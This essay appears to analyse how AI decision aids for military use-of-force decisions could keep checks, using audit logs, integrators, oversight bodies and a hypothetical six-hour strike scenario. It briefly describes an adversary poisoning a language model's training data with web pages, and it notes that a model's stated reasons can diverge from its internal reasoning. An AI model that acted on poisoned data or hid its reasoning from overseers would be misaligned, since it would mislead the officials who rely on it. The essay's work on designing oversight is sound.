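Audit records replace the paper trail of drafts and minutes. Müller and colleagues would log all of a language model's inputs and outputs. They would also compare the reasons a model gives with its internal reasoning, since the two can differ, and watch for supplier updates that change the model's behavior. For a decision to use force, the log should also include doubts that the software left out of a summary, because those would be the hardest for a later inquiry to reconstruct.

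There is little evidence that logs improve a decision while it is being made. They are useful afterwards, but they fail predictably when people avoid the tool that keeps them. In 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen in a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The app's encryption worked. Müller and colleagues use the episode to show what happens when powerful people pick up a convenient tool that nobody has fitted to the job. If the official aid records every hesitation, some of those people will voice their doubts elsewhere. Sealing the log for an inquiry, so that rivals can't leak it straight away, might keep more of them using the official aid.

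### Who would run the checks

Britain already has some of the institutions that these designs need. After the Chilcot inquiry criticised the government's handling of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for planners of military operations. It tells them that anyone may challenge a proposal, explains how to make a "reasonable challenge", and recommends outside opinions, wargames and red teams (groups that attack a plan to find its faults). In 2022 the ministry set up the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which runs such exercises and has worked with the Foreign Office on training in how to challenge.

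The office has the minister's name on it, which should help it be heard. But it works for the minister, whose plans it may need to criticise, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has ever changed a decision to use force.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, wants offices like this to question AI as well as people. Heng's brief in Erskine's collection recommends that Australia's net assessment staff be given the job of challenging AI-enabled intelligence, and that governments make a habit of questioning AI before a crisis. Heng would also use courses, role-playing games and specially commissioned fiction to teach analysts and leaders what the software does badly. But training did not help people in the flight simulations notice what the software had missed, and it may make some people overconfident. Giving staff the job of challenging AI is the stronger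 part of the proposal because it makes someone responsible for looking for omissions.

Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body that would advise everyone involved in a decision to use force. Its members would include lawyers, ethicists, technologists, decision-makers and people from civil society. It would sit alongside the other parts of the military organisation and have strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. Sienknecht mainly wants to close a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine shapes a decision and no human clearly answers for it. The body would take on some of that responsibility by proxy.

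Such a mixed committee would struggle to meet, read secret intelligence and agree within six hours. It could do more good beforehand, by deciding which aids a government may use, for which questions and with which checks. Its independence would depend on who appointed it.

Müller and colleagues focus on *integrators*, the people who fit a finished AI system into an organisation and explain its developers and users to each other. Integrators go unnoticed when they do the job well. Japan's use of naval codes in the Second World War is a warning. Operators reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers discover the plan to attack Midway, and better training might have prevented this. The job is harder with AI because people eventually find out that a code has been broken, but nobody can rerun history to check whether advice to start a war was wrong.

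Müller and colleagues give integrators ten "pillars", or groups of questions, that run from whether to build the system to how to shut it down. For an off-the-shelf language model, they would ask whether anyone can trace its training data and whether its supplier's country has interests in the crisis. They would also build a separate system to check its output against military, political and legal doctrine. Their most practical point is that integrators need a senior post and someone to whom they can report a dangerous configuration, because a president or general can overrule them, or dismiss those who are outside consultants. Integrators also can't rely on the usual trials of rival designs, because the system has only a handful of top users, who change at every election.

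### One strike, three aids

Suppose the missiles hit the warship at dawn, and at noon Central Command proposes a strike on the hostile state's whole coastal missile force. Analysts expect the launchers to scatter at 18:00, so the president has six hours to decide. Nobody in Washington yet knows that the local commander fired without orders, or that the ally hosting the aircraft will refuse to let them take off.

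By 12:20, an aid built only for speed has ranked five options, all of them strikes, and lists a 15% chance of retaliation for the top one. Its summary reduces the State Department's worry about the airfields to "basing under discussion". The principals meet at 13:00, and the president approves the top option at 13:30. When the ally refuses use of the airfields an hour later, planners substitute cruise missiles, which hit at 15:00. At 15:30, American intelligence intercepts a call in which officials in the capital demand to know who told the commander to fire. By then the strike has killed dozens of their soldiers, which gives them a reason to fire back.

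An aid that copies the old delays produces the same options, then locks the "approve" button until 16:20 because such plans used to take about four hours. Officials for defence, diplomacy and law all read the same one-page summary and tick their boxes by 12:45. The switch to cruise missiles doesn't reopen their reviews, and no rule requires anyone to send them the intercepted call. The president presses the button when it unlocks. Some crews have left early, so the missiles destroy fewer launchers but start the same fight.

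An aid that keeps the checks' functions drafts options just as quickly, but they include holding fire and privately demanding an explanation. It hides its own forecast until officials from Defense, State and the CIA have each entered an estimate of the chance that the capital ordered the attack. Their estimates are 80%, 50% and 30%. The aid then shows its forecast of 75% and asks what would change their minds, and all three name an intercepted order or reprimand. Signals intelligence teams start looking for one, and a diplomat telephones the ally. Meanwhile, the ships move out of range and crews prepare the missiles, so a later decision to strike would lose almost no time.

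The ally's refusal arrives at 14:30. The intercepted call arrives at 15:30 and goes straight to the three officials because they had asked for it. The lawyer, who had approved a strike on the coastal force assuming that the capital was attacking, withdraws the approval and records why. When the principals meet at 16:00, the president can still hit the one battery that fired, or demand the commander's arrest and keep the missiles ready.

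The example favors waiting because the call comes in time. If it came at 20:00, the president would have to choose at 17:00 between striking on doubtful evidence and letting the launchers go. The aid would still have shown him what his advisers disagreed about, but it couldn't have made the choice easier. If the capital had ordered the attack, the only benefit of waiting would have been confirmation, and the launchers that escaped might fire again.

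### A missile in flight, and an offer on the telephone

If another missile is 100 seconds from the ship, the aid should not ask for a second opinion or apply its four-hour lock, because the delay could get the crew killed. The ship's defences should fire under rules that officers wrote beforehand. The checks belong months earlier, while officers are writing those rules and lawyers and aviation experts can ask how the system will tell a missile from an airliner. Once the ship is safe, any proposal to retaliate should go back to the slower process, because the need for a fast defence doesn't make a reprisal urgent.

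Checks are harder to build into nuclear warning systems, because the response might be a nuclear launch. Advocates hope faster detection will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues object that someone must check the warning, since a system with excellent average accuracy can still occasionally raise a false alarm. If the software saved three minutes and checking the warning took five, the president would have two minutes less to think.

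Benjamin Zala's brief for Erskine proposes limiting what AI-assisted warnings are used for, and gives evasive manoeuvres as a suitable use. This limit is sensible because a government that moves a submarine on a false alarm can order it back. Müller and colleagues also propose that weapons used in an initial attack be able to stand down or self-destruct at the last minute. This would make a launch slightly less final, though an enemy would try hard to learn the abort signal.

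An offer to de-escalate also tests the designs. Suppose that at 14:00 the hostile state offers to arrest the commander and withdraw its launchers if Washington announces by 16:00 that it won't strike that day. The speed-only aid has no option to accept, and the planners are busy replacing the aircraft. The aid that copies delays treats acceptance as a new proposal and locks it for four hours, so the offer lapses. The third aid lets the president accept a one-day halt with no other approval. It also prompts for another reading of the offer, which may be a trick to let the launchers scatter, and for satellite passes to check. If the offer is a trick, the United States loses some targets but can strike again the next day.

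### Matching the check to the act

These cases suggest that the right check depends on whether a government can reverse the action and how much time it really has, and that simpler rules would fail in some cases.

| Rule | Shooting down an incoming missile | Striking the coastal force | Halting attacks for a day | Using nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wait for everything | Crew dies waiting | Helps if someone uses the time | Offer may lapse | Wait is probably too short |
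| Depends only on time available | Automatic | Planners can shrink the review by naming a deadline | Quick | Review may vanish in a rushed crisis |
| Depends only on reversibility | Too slow, since a mistake could destroy an airliner | Full review | One approval | Full review |
| Depends on both | Review the firing rules in advance | Full review within six hours | One approval | Full review unless the president delays or rejects the order |

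The combined rule needs someone other than the planners to confirm the deadline. Generals in 1914 believed in their timetables, and officers who want a strike will tend to find reasons why it can't wait. A separate intelligence team should estimate when the launchers will move and give a range. Officials also need to classify actions as reversible or irreversible before a crisis, since even a one-day halt may be irreversible if it lets an enemy surround a garrison.

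### Leaders who switch the checks off

A president who finds these checks irritating can order the staff to remove them. In a democracy he usually has the right to do so, and a secret check that he could not remove would repeat Laird's stalling in software. Designers can, however, make the waiver visible. Waiving a check should take seconds, and the record should include the president's name and reason. In the United States, the report that the War Powers Resolution already requires within 48 hours could list any checks the president waived.

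Designers can also give leaders fewer reasons to want a waiver. Müller and colleagues warn that users will bypass a system that is too restrictive or complicated, perhaps by asking a free public chatbot instead. If a government required six checks for every decision, people would soon waive or bypass them all. One reason to keep the checks at a few irreversible steps is that people might tolerate them there.

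### Adversaries who learn the rules

An enemy that knew about a fixed four-hour wait could plan to finish its attack before the wait ended. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's collection, describes a hypothetical case in which clumsy AI governance slows a state's decisions enough to weaken deterrence. Keeping the length of the wait secret would help a little. Letting preparations continue during the review would help more, because the response would then be late by hours at most. Hardening forces to survive a first strike may protect deliberation better than any change to the software.

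Adversaries may try to fake the evidence that a check depends on. Müller and colleagues imagine an adversary filling millions of web pages with advice never to attack it, in the hope that a language model will be trained on them. A more ordinary trick would be to stage the intercepted call. If blaming a rogue commander worked once, a hostile state might do it after every attack. An aid can show the president how often the state has used that excuse and whether it ever punished anyone, so he can judge how far to trust the next call.
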